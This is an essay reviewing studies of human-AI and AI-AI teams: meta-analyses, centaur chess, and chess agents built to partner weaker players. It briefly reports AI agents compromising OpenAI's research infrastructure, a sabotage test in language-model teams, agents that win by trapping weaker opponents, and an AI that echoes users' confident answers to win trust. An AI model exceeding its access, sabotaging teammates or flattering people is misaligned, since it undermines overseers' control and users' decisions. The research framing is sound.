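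People mostly defend this view for particular tasks. Pranav Rajpurkar, who develops medical AI at Harvard, defends it for reading some chest X-rays. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes his team's randomised study of 227 radiologists, in which an AI model outperformed 78% of them on a standard measure of accuracy. But radiologists who had the AI's help were no more accurate on average, because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI alone read the X-rays it is confident about. Clinicians would read the rest and see the AI's opinion only when they were unsure. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly argues that research teams should give each task to whoever has shown more competence at it, and should not keep a person "ceremonially" in the loop.

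Few people defend the view for all tasks, though the writer Gwern comes close. avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, summarises him as predicting that no useful combination of human and machine will last more than ten years, because the human will soon be only a liability. Gwern was discussing board games, and a commenter objected that such games, with limited options and nothing hidden, reveal little about other work. Gwern answered that advocates of human-machine teams had been the first to draw general lessons from chess.

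### Experiments with people and AI

The main evidence for this view is a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

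| Human and AI together, compared with | g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in tasks that involve creating something | +0.19 (not significant) |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 |

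AI helped people, but on average the stronger party would have done better alone. Where the AI was stronger, involving a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. The result for creative tasks comes from only 34 of the 370 comparisons, though it differs significantly from the result for decisions.

One set of experiments suggests why relative skill matters. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

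A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that the person and the AI err independently, and that the pair is always right when both of them are. Exactly one of them is right on about 48% of the hotel reviews, and the pair's score of 69% means that people chose the right side in about 60% of those cases. They would have been right in 69% of those cases if they had always sided with the AI. With the birds, people chose the right side in about 86% of such cases, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves.

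The bird experiment is also a counterexample to always removing the weaker partner. The AI was the weaker partner, and removing it would have lowered accuracy from 90% to 81%.

In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the average mostly reflects how well people judge AI advice. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average effect was positive but far from statistically significant.

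Newer studies of generative AI show the same pattern. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find, read and code the studies, with small checks by hand. The October 2026 run covered 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure is less certain, since only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons had a score for the AI alone. Pairs that divided the work into separate parts tended to do better, which favours something like Rajpurkar's proposal over having both parties judge every case.

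The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical participant had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten papers included such feedback. When people received the AI's explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31. When they received both, g was +0.3, though the uncertainty interval included zero. None of the experiments deliberately varied feedback, so other differences between them might explain the gap.

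Conversation may help too. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analyses data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right and OpenAI's GPT-4o alone got 71%, but people who could discuss the questions with GPT-4o did better than either. They improved even on questions that GPT-4o could not solve alone. This is an exception to the claim that a weaker human lowers a stronger AI's performance. However, GPT-4o is an old model, and the gap between it and the participants was modest by current standards.

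Results in medicine also depend on how people use the AI. In a trial of 50 physicians described in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who used a model customised for collaboration scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher than clinicians with conventional resources. The AI helped these clinicians, but the comparison doesn't show that they improved on what the AI could do alone.

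### Teams of language models

Weaker partners can also hold back a stronger one when all the partners are language models. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) put language models in teams of four without assigning roles. The models discussed each problem for four rounds and then voted.

Some of the problems were exercises that psychologists use with human teams. In one, the team has crash-landed on the moon and must rank 15 items by their value for survival. The researchers gave one model NASA's reasoning about every item, which made it the expert. Even when the other three models were told which one was the expert, the team's ranking had 82% more error than the expert's own. The team had 59% more error than the expert in a similar exercise about a shipwreck and 74% more in one about choosing a student president. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research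 showing that human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

The models tended to average opinions instead of deferring to the expert. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a portable heater up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the moon in heated spacesuits. Another model praised the argument and proposed eighth place as a compromise. In two of the three exercises, teams that compromised more fell significantly further behind their expert. Teams of eight also did worse than teams of four or two.

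The researchers then tested teams of stronger models on 100 questions from each of five standard benchmarks. Here the expert on each question was whichever model did best on it.

| Benchmark | Best single model | Team that did not know the expert | Team that knew the expert | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic subjects) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
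| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

Pappu and colleagues calculated their reported losses of 6.3% to 41.1% from teams that did not know who the expert was, although they describe the losses as occurring even when teams knew. They measured the losses against the score a team would get by always following a member with the right answer. Teams that knew who the expert was beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks.

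This only partly weakens the case for removing the weaker models. A real team isn't told which member will do best on each question. Without that information, the teams did slightly worse than the best single model on four benchmarks and much worse on MATH-500. A developer who could not identify the expert for each question would have done better using the best model alone, and would have paid for less computation.

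One advantage of the habit of averaging was that it helped teams resist sabotage. In the two survival exercises, the team's result was barely worse when the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. However, no member of these teams had expert information, so the test does not show whether a team could resist a saboteur who was also its most capable member, which is the harder case for safety.

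### Human-plus-engine chess

Chess has a longer record of what happens as the machine improves. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, former world champion Garry Kasparov recalls wanting people and engines to play as partners and produce the best chess ever seen. In the largest tournaments of this kind, held between 2005 and 2008, players could consult any program they liked.

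In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Ken Regan used a later engine to grade 850 performances from those events and about as many by engines playing alone. Of the 100 performances that agreed most often with the later engine's choices, 85 came from teams with a human. But the teams' average error per move was slightly higher than the engines'. The human partners may have added something in those years, though probably not much.

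In correspondence chess, players have days for each move, and the international federation allows engines. Jon Edwards, the 32nd world champion, describes the human's shrinking role in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In 2017, he beat the Russian champion with an opening move whose strength engines missed unless they searched deeply. Engines built on neural networks then removed most such chances. Edwards won the world title with only two wins, one of which he owed to a clerical error. In another game of that final, he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make his opponent advance a pawn, a plan that engines could not foresee, but he only drew.

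The next world championship began in 2022 and had produced 126 draws and no wins when a player counted the results in *ELO rating*, a forum thread on the chess site Lichess. The same player counted 136 draws and one decisive game in a 2024 qualifying event. The loser of that game blundered badly with a move that was not among the engine's top five suggestions.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution had already concluded in *The Age of the Centaur is Over* (2017) that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to teams of humans and engines. Its evidence was that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by self-play, had beaten a champion engine. That match compared two programs, so it could not show what a person would add to either. The draws since 2020 are better evidence, but two teams whose humans helped equally would also draw. In *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*,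 a discussion on LessWrong, participants suggested a direct test in which strong players using engines would play against engines alone. One participant thought the answer was already obvious and that anyone who wanted to win should remove the human and buy more computing power.

In centaur chess, people used to help partly by choosing between programs that disagreed. According to Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), choosing between programs matters again because the leading engines work on different principles, but a program now does the choosing. Combining different players can evidently still be useful when the human has nothing left to add.

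### What people still contribute

Unlike chess engines, AI agents still often get human help on long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people intervened at least once in more than half of its agents' successful research tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four to eight hours. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) incorrectly gives those hours as the agents' own working time. People at OpenAI also still set research priorities and decide whether to deploy a system.

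Not all of these interventions were rescues, and a researcher who notices that an agent has misunderstood an experiment is not the weaker partner at that moment. The figures are therefore a good reason to keep people in long research tasks for now, but poor evidence that a partner who is worse at everything would help. They may also soon be out of date, since they run only to July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

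A partner who lowers the average score may still prevent disasters. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves make this point about medical diagnosis and bail decisions, where rare errors can be very harmful. Suppose an AI makes a minor error, which does 1 point of harm, in 5% of cases and a disastrous one, which does 500, in 0.1%. Its errors do an average of 0.55 points of harm per case. If adding a person raises minor errors to 9% but halves the disasters, the pair is less accurate than the AI alone, but the average harm falls to 0.34 points.

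This argument works only if the person catches the disasters. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed experiments in which 1,621 people received an AI's answer and explanation but could not discuss them. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. A person whose only role is to approve an AI's recommendations may therefore be a weak check when the AI is wrong.

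People can also act as a check without being partners in the task. In July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service used for training and restored it with more restrictions. Designers could remove people from the individual steps but leave them able to stop the whole process. People could then still stop dangerous behaviour that they notice, but they may notice less if they no longer do the work.

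### When the person has to stay

In many settings, the weaker partner is the person the AI is supposed to serve, or the person with the authority to decide. Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang (2025) note in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that people often still make the final decision when the stakes are high. A judge who predicts reoffending less accurately than a program is still legally responsible for the bail decision. A cook who wants tomato soup cannot leave the choice to a better cook who doesn't know her taste. The case for deferring to a fallible person is strongest on questions about what that person wants.

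A machine can take over the work without taking over these decisions. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) describes the position of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who rejects the idea that more automation must mean less human control. A digital camera, for example, sets focus and exposure automatically but leaves the photographer in charge of the picture.

If the person makes the final decision, the AI's accuracy matters only when she listens to it. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, assume that she follows her own judgement when she is confident. When she is unsure, she accepts the AI's answer with probability

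r = 1 − d,

where d is how often the AI disagrees with her on the cases she is confident about. If it contradicts her on 20% of those, she takes its advice on only 80% of the cases where she needs help.

Amin and colleagues therefore train two models. One learns to agree with people on cases where people are confident, and the other learns to be right on cases where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows the advice of whichever model is more confident. They tested the system on photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse.

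| | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Switching between two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

People alone scored 65.1%, so switching helped them considerably. But the switching system would have scored 7.5 points higher without them, which is the original objection behind the fourth view. The people were simulated using answers and confidence estimates from a small study. The researchers also stopped training the individual models early so that people could still contribute.

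In this simulation, the AI loses nothing by agreeing with a confident person, because she never changes her mind. Real people sometimes reconsider when an adviser contradicts them. An AI that learns to echo their confident answers, including the wrong ones, gains more trust elsewhere but loses the chance to correct them. That trade could be bad for a doctor who is sure of a mistaken diagnosis.

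## Is working with a weaker partner a separate ability? The chess experiments

When the weaker partner can't be replaced, a designer choosing between two AI systems would normally pick the one that does better alone. This is right only if the stronger system is also the better partner. Hamade and colleagues tested this in chess. They built three programs that lose heavily to a leading engine at ordinary chess, then paired each with a weak teammate and had them play against the engine and an identical teammate. Each program's team beat the engine's team.

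The experiments test skill-compatibility, which is how well a strong agent performs when it shares control of the task with a much weaker one. The stronger member of each team is called the senior and the weaker one the junior.

### Leela and Maia

The engine is Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Leela then searches by following promising moves from the current position, evaluating the positions they lead to, and updating its ratings of the moves that began each line. It spends more of the search on moves that keep scoring well. Leela learned from games against itself, so its estimates are for games in which both sides keep playing like Leela.

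Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the higher-rated player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%. Leela's rating in these experiments was about 3050.

The junior partner was usually Maia, which a research group at the University of Toronto built with colleagues elsewhere by adapting the AlphaZero and Leela framework to learn from human games, according to the group's site (CSSLab, 2020). Maia has nine versions, one for each 100-point band of Lichess ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each learned from 12 million games. Leela's network is trained to find the best move, while Maia's is trained to predict the move a person at its level would make. Maia also doesn't search ahead through possible moves, because search made its predictions worse,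 according to *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*.

Maia 1100, the weakest version, is a very weak partner for Leela. Their ratings come from different scales, but if we took them at face value, Maia's expected score under the formula would be about one point in every 75,000 games against Leela.

### Two games for a mixed team

Hamade and colleagues used two forms of team chess. In Stochastic Tag Team, the pieces move as usual, but a coin toss before each move decides whether the senior or the junior plays it. The partners cannot discuss their plans. In a game of 40 moves a side, each team would switch players about 20 times.

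The coin prevents the senior from planning around its partner. If the two alternated, the senior would know that the junior would move next and that its own turn would follow. With a coin, the senior cannot tell which of the positions it creates the junior will have to play.

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a plan needs three more accurate moves from the team, and that the senior always finds them. If the junior finds each one with probability f, the chance of completing the plan is

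((1 + f) / 2)³.

If the moves are obvious enough for the junior to find 90% of the time, the plan succeeds about 86% of the time. If they are so subtle that the junior finds them only 30% of the time, it succeeds about 27% of the time. A senior that ignores how likely the junior is to find the moves will overvalue subtle plans.

The coin tosses also make the results more informative because they make each game different. Without them, two programs that always choose the same move in the same position could repeat the same game indefinitely, and a thousand copies of one game provide no more evidence than one.

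Hand and Brain is a chess variant that people play for fun. On every turn, the senior (the "brain") names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the junior (the "hand") chooses which knight to move and where. The senior cannot explain what it had in mind.

The two games divide control differently. In Stochastic Tag Team, one partner makes the whole decision and the other may have to continue from the result on the next turn, as when a car hands control to its driver. The pairs of language models that took turns writing a mathematical solution shared control in much the same way. In Hand and Brain, every decision has two parts, and the value of the senior's part depends on what the junior does with it. This is closer to an AI that recommends a general course of action and leaves a person to carry it out.

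### Three ways to build a better senior

Tree keeps the deep search but uses Maia to guide it. An ordinary search mostly examines moves that a strong player would make, so Leela may hardly consider the blunder its partner is about to make. Maia's predictions direct some of the search to moves a junior is likely to play. Tree can then avoid lines in which a natural-looking move loses.

Expector has a much shorter horizon. It chooses the move that gives its team the highest expected chance of winning after the next two moves, averaged over who might play them. In Stochastic Tag Team, these are the opponents' reply and the team's own next move. Either the senior or the junior may make each of them, which gives four equally likely cases. We can write the value of a candidate move m as

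¼ Σ V(m, x, y),

where x is whoever makes the reply, y is whoever makes the team's next move, V is the estimated chance of winning after both, and the sum runs over the four cases. To keep the calculation manageable, Expector considers only its five most promising moves.

In Hand and Brain, the senior names a type of piece, knowing that the junior will play but not which move the junior will choose. A winning knight move is a poor reason to name the knight if the junior would probably move the other knight.

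Hamade and colleagues made Attuned by training Leela's network further on games played by mixed teams. A position that is winning for two superhuman players but too difficult for a junior will lead to losses in these games, so the network can learn to value it less. Tree and Expector use a model of the junior as they play, whereas Attuned relies on what its network learned about juniors in training.

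The three agents resemble the cooks that Carroll and colleagues built for *Overcooked*. Expector is like the cook that planned around a clone's predicted moves, and Attuned is like the cook that learned by practising with a clone. However, Maia is a far better model than those clones because it learned from millions of games instead of about eight.

### A choice between two moves

Suppose it is Expector's turn in Stochastic Tag Team and it has two good moves. One sacrifices a rook to begin a sharp attack that wins only with an accurate follow-up. The other trades queens and leaves the team with a slightly better position that is easy to play. The table gives invented numbers for the team's chance of winning in each case.

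| Who makes the opponents' reply | Who makes the team's next move | Attack | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | Senior | 75% | 60% |
| Senior | Junior | 25% | 56% |
| Junior | Senior | 85% | 70% |
| Junior | Junior | 35% | 62% |
| Average | | 55% | 62% |

Leela in effect uses only the top row, where superhuman players make both moves, and rates the attack 15 points higher than the trade. Expector averages all four rows and rates the trade 7 points higher. An engine used to review the game later would mark the trade as a mistake.

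The attack fails because of the two rows in which the team's own junior moves next. If the coin were weighted so that the senior made the team's next move more than about 66% of the time, Expector would attack too. It gives up the stronger line only because the junior may have to continue it, not because it generally favors safe or simple moves.

Barthelemy recommends that engines offer beginners simplified advice. In this example, Expector picks the simpler move without any rule about simplicity. It only has to predict well what the junior would do after each alternative.

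### The results

Hamade and colleagues measured each agent's win-share, the percentage of available points it won when a draw counts as half a win. Each result comes from 1,000 to 10,000 games, so the 95% margin of error is at most about three percentage points for the smallest samples and one for the largest. In the team games, the opponents were Leela and the same kind of junior.

Tree, Expector and Attuned all scored above 50% in both team games, with a highest score of 66.5%. In ordinary chess, with no juniors, none of them scored more than 14% against Leela.

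The Elo formula makes these scores easier to compare. The right-hand column is our conversion.

| Contest | Score against Leela or its team | Equivalent difference in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Best result by any of the three agents, in a team | 66.5% | +119 |
| Best result by any of the three agents, alone | 14% | −315 |
| A variant of Attuned, in a team | 52% | +14 |
| The same variant, alone | 36.5% | −96 |
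| Maia alone against Leela's team, in Hand and Brain | 40% | −70 |

If only chess strength mattered, Leela would win in both settings, though perhaps by less in the team games because the juniors would add noise. Noise could erase Leela's advantage but not reverse it, so some other quality must have made these agents the better seniors.

The variant of Attuned in the table was much stronger in ordinary chess than the three main agents, but it had only a slight advantage in a team. This suggests a trade-off between playing well alone and playing well with a junior, but it is weak evidence that the trade-off is unavoidable. Expector looks only two moves past its own, so it would be bad at ordinary chess whatever it assumed about its partner. A faster computer or a better design might recover much of the ordinary chess strength these agents lost.

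A single program could also do both, playing like Leela when alone and like Expector when it has a junior, as long as it could detect which situation it was in. The experiment shows that being strong does not make a program skill-compatible, but it does not rule out that a strong program could become so.

The last row of the table suggests how little a senior can contribute in Hand and Brain. Maia playing alone, as both brain and hand, still took 40% of the points against a team in which Leela named the pieces. A superhuman adviser that could only name a piece improved a weak player's performance by about 70 Elo points.

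### Could something simpler explain it?

Both teams have the same junior, Maia, so its blunders hurt both teams equally on average. The difference in score therefore has to come from the seniors.

Hamade and colleagues also used Maia as a senior to test whether their agents had won simply by becoming more like Maia. Partners with similar styles might coordinate well even if neither is strong, as agents from the same training run do in Hanabi. Maia matches a Maia junior's style far more closely than Leela does, but it did worse as a senior than the designed agents. A good senior in these games apparently needs to find strong moves and also recognise which of them its partner can follow up.

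Neither ability helps if the senior is prepared for the wrong partner, as happened with the weakened Stockfish that matched Maia's strength but not its style. How well that preparation transfers to new partners is a separate question.

Stochastic Tag Team is a different game from chess, Leela never trained for it, and programs generally do better at the games they were designed for, so we think these results are not entirely surprising. But developers assume that solo skill carries over to teamwork whenever they choose the system with the best solo score to work with a person. The size of the reversal is also hard to predict from first principles. It was far from obvious that a program at least 315 Elo points weaker than Leela could be the better teammate.

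However, the scores do not show how a senior won. In Stochastic Tag Team, a senior can help its own junior by leaving it easy positions, or set traps for the opposing junior, who also plays half of that team's moves. Both raise the win-share, but only the first would be welcome in a system meant to assist people.

### A different partner with the same goal

All of the agents, including Leela, have the same fixed goal of winning. None of them models any uncertainty about its partner's goal or learns about that goal during the game. The agents differ in what they assume about other players' moves. The other players in Leela's training were superhuman, while the three designed agents assume a mixture of seniors and juniors.

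The experiment is therefore good evidence for Carroll and colleagues' view that an AI should have a realistic model of its imperfect partners. In some ways it is better evidence than the Hanabi and Diplomacy results, in which self-play agents failed largely because their conventions were unfamiliar. In the chess experiment, the partner is bad at the game, and allowing for that weakness still improves results.

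The chess experiments leave open whether broad training is enough. Hamade and colleagues compared their agents with a program that had never played with a weak partner. They did not test a program trained with hundreds of different partners, which might do just as well as their agents with Maia and better with the weakened Stockfish. Attuned may even support the case for broad training, since it is an ordinary engine that became a better partner when its training games included juniors.

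The chess results also have little bearing on whether an AI should be uncertain about its goal. Both partners want to checkmate the same king, so the senior cannot misunderstand the junior's wishes. If the junior were a child who wanted to try out a favourite opening, a senior that steered the game away from it would be a worse partner, even though it would win more often.

The results also don't refute the argument for removing the weaker partner, because Leela without a junior would do much better than any of these teams. The rules require a junior, as a law might require a judge to make a bail decision, and the experiment shows what a designer can do within that limit.

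### How good a substitute is Maia?

Every junior in the study was a program. Whether the results apply to people depends largely on how closely Maia resembles them.

Maia 1100 resembles weaker human players more than other engines do. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tested several programs on moves from real games. For the least skilled of three groups of players, Maia 1100 predicted 51.5% of the moves, compared with 40.0% for the strongest setting of Leela and 36.9% for the strongest setting of Stockfish. No program could reach 100%, because two people with the same rating often choose different moves. Still, Maia 1100 failed to predict nearly half of the moves, and those may include some of the blunders that decide games.

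The nine original versions of Maia also don't improve with rating as consistently as we would expect. Tang and colleagues found that the chance of finding the correct move rose steadily with rating in only 1% of a random sample of positions. One version might find the right move, the next might blunder, and the one after that might be right again. Maia-2, which they built as a single model of all skill levels, raised the share of positions with steady improvement to 27%. A senior designed around Maia 1100 may therefore have adapted partly to the quirks of that network as well as to the habits of players rated 1100.

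In team chess, Maia might also stop playing like a person. It learned from games between players of similar strength, but a junior with a superhuman teammate will face positions that ordinary players never reach. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) tested this with a team that chose at random between Maia's and Leela's recommended moves, which is very close to Stochastic Tag Team. Most of the human biases it tested for remained. Maia favored captures and checks more than Leela did, castled more often, and tended to bring out its major pieces, as chess clubs teach beginners to do. But it was no less likely than Leela to move pieces backwards, although people tend to overlook such moves.

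Better substitutes now exist. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicted 57.1% of people's moves in a test on fast online games. The original Maia predicted 51.6% of the same moves, even with the version closest to each player's rating. Maia-3 also uses the preceding moves, which may reveal a player's plan. According to Maia Chess, the project's public site, its current network covers ratings from 600 to 2600, so researchers could test seniors with much weaker juniors than Maia 1100.

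Leela has also changed. A new network design by Monroe and colleagues made it more than 100 Elo points stronger, and versions that use the design have beaten Stockfish in major computer tournaments. Monroe and colleagues mention the skill-compatibility work but tested their models on strength, prediction and interpretability, not on teamwork. Hamade and colleagues used one strong engine, so a newer Leela might be a better or worse senior than the one they tested.

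Chess is also an unusually convenient setting. Expector can use the rules to calculate exactly which position each move leads to. Both players see the whole board, millions of recorded games show what weak players do, and an engine can give a good estimate of who is winning. A designer building an Expector for drivers or hospital staff would lack most of this. The basic calculation would be the same, but errors in the predicted behaviour, the predicted consequences and the assumed goal could each change which action looks best.

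### Tests with people

Experiments on teams of people and chess programs are scarce. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) surveyed chess research from 2023 to 2026, counting multiple versions of the same work as one study. Only 7 of the 84 studies in its main sample measured how well people and AI complement each other, and none of the studies of language models did.

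Ciancarini and Pareschi want such studies to compare the team with each partner alone, as Vaccaro and colleagues did. Hamade and colleagues instead asked whether the same junior does better with one senior than with another. This comparison is the relevant one for a developer who has already decided to keep the person on the team. An experiment could make this comparison without measuring how well either partner plays alone.

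Some work with people has tested related abilities. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, a program that adjusts its strength to the player it faces. In a large online trial with people rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from theirs by only 49 Elo points on average. But Allie was their opponent, so it had to play at their level, whereas a good senior has to play well above its partner's level and still leave positions the partner can handle.

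The closest later experiment used Hand and Brain. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) recruited 21 members of a chess club, rated from 400 to 2200. Each played a full game with Maia 1500 as a teammate against a program about as strong as the player. Before every move, the player chose whether to be the brain or the hand.

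The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4, a win-share of 71%. If the opposing programs were as evenly matched as the researchers intended, this suggests that Maia helped, but with only 21 games the margin of error is about 17 points. The players did not play comparable games alone or with any other partner, so the experiment did not test whether a senior designed for weaker partners would do better with people than Leela would. Maia was also not the stronger partner in every team.

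On scales from 0 to 6, the players rated their trust in Maia at 3.0 on average and their satisfaction with it at 2.7. They did not know how strong it was and had to judge from its moves. After losing a knight early on, one player preferred to be the brain, to "limit the amount of moves that the AI could screw up in". This is much the same reasoning as Expector's, with a person as the senior and a program as the unreliable junior.

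Switching roles may have made teams play worse. On turns when players switched, the team's move lost an average of 79 centipawns according to Stockfish, compared with 60 when they kept the same role. The positions before a switch were not significantly more critical than others, so harder positions do not obviously explain the gap. But players chose when to switch, and may have done so when they were already confused.

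The interviews point to a difference between people and Maia that could affect the results in either direction. When Maia is the hand, it picks the most natural move with the piece the brain has named, whereas a person tries to work out why the brain named it. One player wondered, "Why does it want me to move that piece?" and considered that there might be a deeper reason. Another said being the hand led to second-guessing. With a superhuman brain, there often would be a deeper reason, and a person might find a strong move that Maia would miss. But a person might also look for a brilliant idea behind a choice Expector had made because the obvious move was good enough.

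## Does adapting to a weaker player help or exploit it?

Hamade and colleagues analysed the games move by move to find out whether Tree, Expector and Attuned had won by helping their own juniors or by setting traps for their opponents' juniors.

### How the chess study measured influence

They scored each move by how far it lowered the team's chance of winning, using Leela's estimates. If the chance was 60% before a move and 55% after it, the move lost 5 percentage points. A perfect move loses nothing. The table gives the average loss per move when Expector's team played Leela's in Stochastic Tag Team, where a coin toss decides which partner moves.

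| | Expector's team | Leela's team |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| Junior (Maia 1100) | 3.37 | 4.21 |

Expector's own moves were 0.21 points worse than Leela's, but its junior's moves were 0.84 points better than the other junior's, even though both juniors were the same program. Tree and Attuned also played worse moves than Leela while their juniors played better ones, but their net gain was smaller.

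The gap between the juniors does not show whether Expector helped one or harmed the other. A direct comparison is also misleading, because a team that is winning faces different positions from a team that is losing. Hamade and colleagues got round this by using the coin tosses. The opposing junior sometimes moves just after the senior and sometimes just after the senior's own junior, so they could compare the same player's moves in the same set of games. They measured three effects:

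- Tricking is how much more the opposing junior loses when it moves just after the senior than when it moves just after the senior's junior.
- Helping is how much less the senior's own junior loses when the senior, and not the junior, made the team's previous move.
- The indirect effect is the gap between the two juniors when neither senior made either of the last two half-moves, so that any influence must come from earlier in the game.

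| Effect, in points | Expector | Tree | Attuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking | 1.38 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Helping, when Leela made the reply in between | 1.88 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Helping, when the opposing junior made it | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Indirect | −0.18 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

All three agents tricked the opposing junior, while Leela, an ordinary strong engine, did not. Attuned's helping figures are above zero but no better than Leela's in the same games. Expector both helped and tricked on a large scale. It has to choose its move before the coin decides who replies, so the same moves must often have done both.

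The indirect effect is harder to interpret, because a gap between the juniors could mean that one had easier positions or that the other had harder ones. A further test by Hamade and colleagues helps by comparing how much Maia lost on its next move after Leela or Tree chose a move in the same positions. Maia lost about 0.3 points more after Tree's moves. It lost about 0.9 points more in positions that Tree's team had reached than in those Leela's team had reached, whichever of the two chose the move. Most of Tree's effect on its opponents therefore came from the positions it had steered the game into, and only a little from immediate traps. With Expector, the choice of move mattered more than the positions.

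### Where the gains came from in Hand and Brain

In Hand and Brain, where the senior only names a type of piece, Hamade and colleagues compared each move with the one the junior would have made if free to move any piece. Expector's instructions improved its junior's moves by 0.3 points on average, while Tree's made them about 0.2 points worse. Yet Tree was the best agent in this game, scoring 60% of the points against Leela's team, compared with Expector's 56.5%.

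Tree cannot have won by improving its junior's choices. Some of its advantage came from its opponents playing worse. When Tree overruled its junior and got the move it wanted, the opponents' next move lost 4.8 points on average, compared with 3.8 after Leela did the same. Tree's junior also seems to have had easier positions, since with a free choice of piece it would have lost 3.29 points a move, compared with 3.75 for Leela's junior.

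A developer who chose an AI partner by score alone would pick Tree, the only one of the three agents that clearly made its teammate's decisions worse.

### How well the skill transfers

Hamade and colleagues also built versions of the three agents for Maia 1900, which imitates players at about the 83rd percentile, and then swapped the juniors. The table shows each agent's share of the points against Leela's team.

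| Agent and game | Built for Maia 1900, tested with Maia 1100 | Built for Maia 1100, tested with Maia 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, Stochastic Tag Team | 51.0% | 41.5% |
| Expector, Stochastic Tag Team | 55.0% | 53.0% |
| Attuned, Stochastic Tag Team | 52.0% | 51.5% |
| Tree, Hand and Brain | 57.0% | 52.5% |
| Expector, Hand and Brain | 51.5% | 45.5% |
| Attuned, Hand and Brain | 54.0% | 37.5% |

Agents built for the stronger junior, Maia 1900, always did at least slightly better than Leela with the weaker one, Maia 1100. Agents built for Maia 1100 lost to Leela in three of the six tests with Maia 1900. Hamade and colleagues suggest that these agents play objectively worse moves to set traps, and that the moves backfire when Maia 1900 does not fall for them. An agent built for Maia 1900 sets fewer traps, and being too cautious with Maia 1100 does not hurt it.

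If this is right, a designer who is unsure of the players' skill should assume more skill when the aim is to beat an opponent. The advice may not hold when the aim is to help, because an assistant that overestimates its partner chooses plans the partner cannot complete.

The agents also had some success with imitations of individual players. Hamade and colleagues used as juniors 23 versions of Maia, each trained to copy one player rated between 1400 and 1900. Expector predicted each junior with the generic Maia closest to that player's rating. Expector's median score was 53.3%, and it clearly beat Leela's team with 18 of the 23 juniors. The other five results were inconclusive.

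Expector gained much more from a model of the individual player. In a separate test with imitations of two players, it scored 57% and 53% when it used a generic Maia, and 68% and 66.5% when it used a model of the specific player being imitated. But a version of Tree built around one of these players did worse than the generic version.

Agents built for Maia lost to Leela's team when the junior was the weakened Stockfish, which matches Maia 1100's strength but not its style. Likewise, an Expector built for the weakened Stockfish scored 55% with it but 43.5% with Maia. A rating indicates how often a player errs, but a partner needs to predict which moves the player will miss. Because style matters as well as skill, a designer cannot prepare an AI for weak partners just by having it practise with any weak player.

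### The same prediction under two rewards

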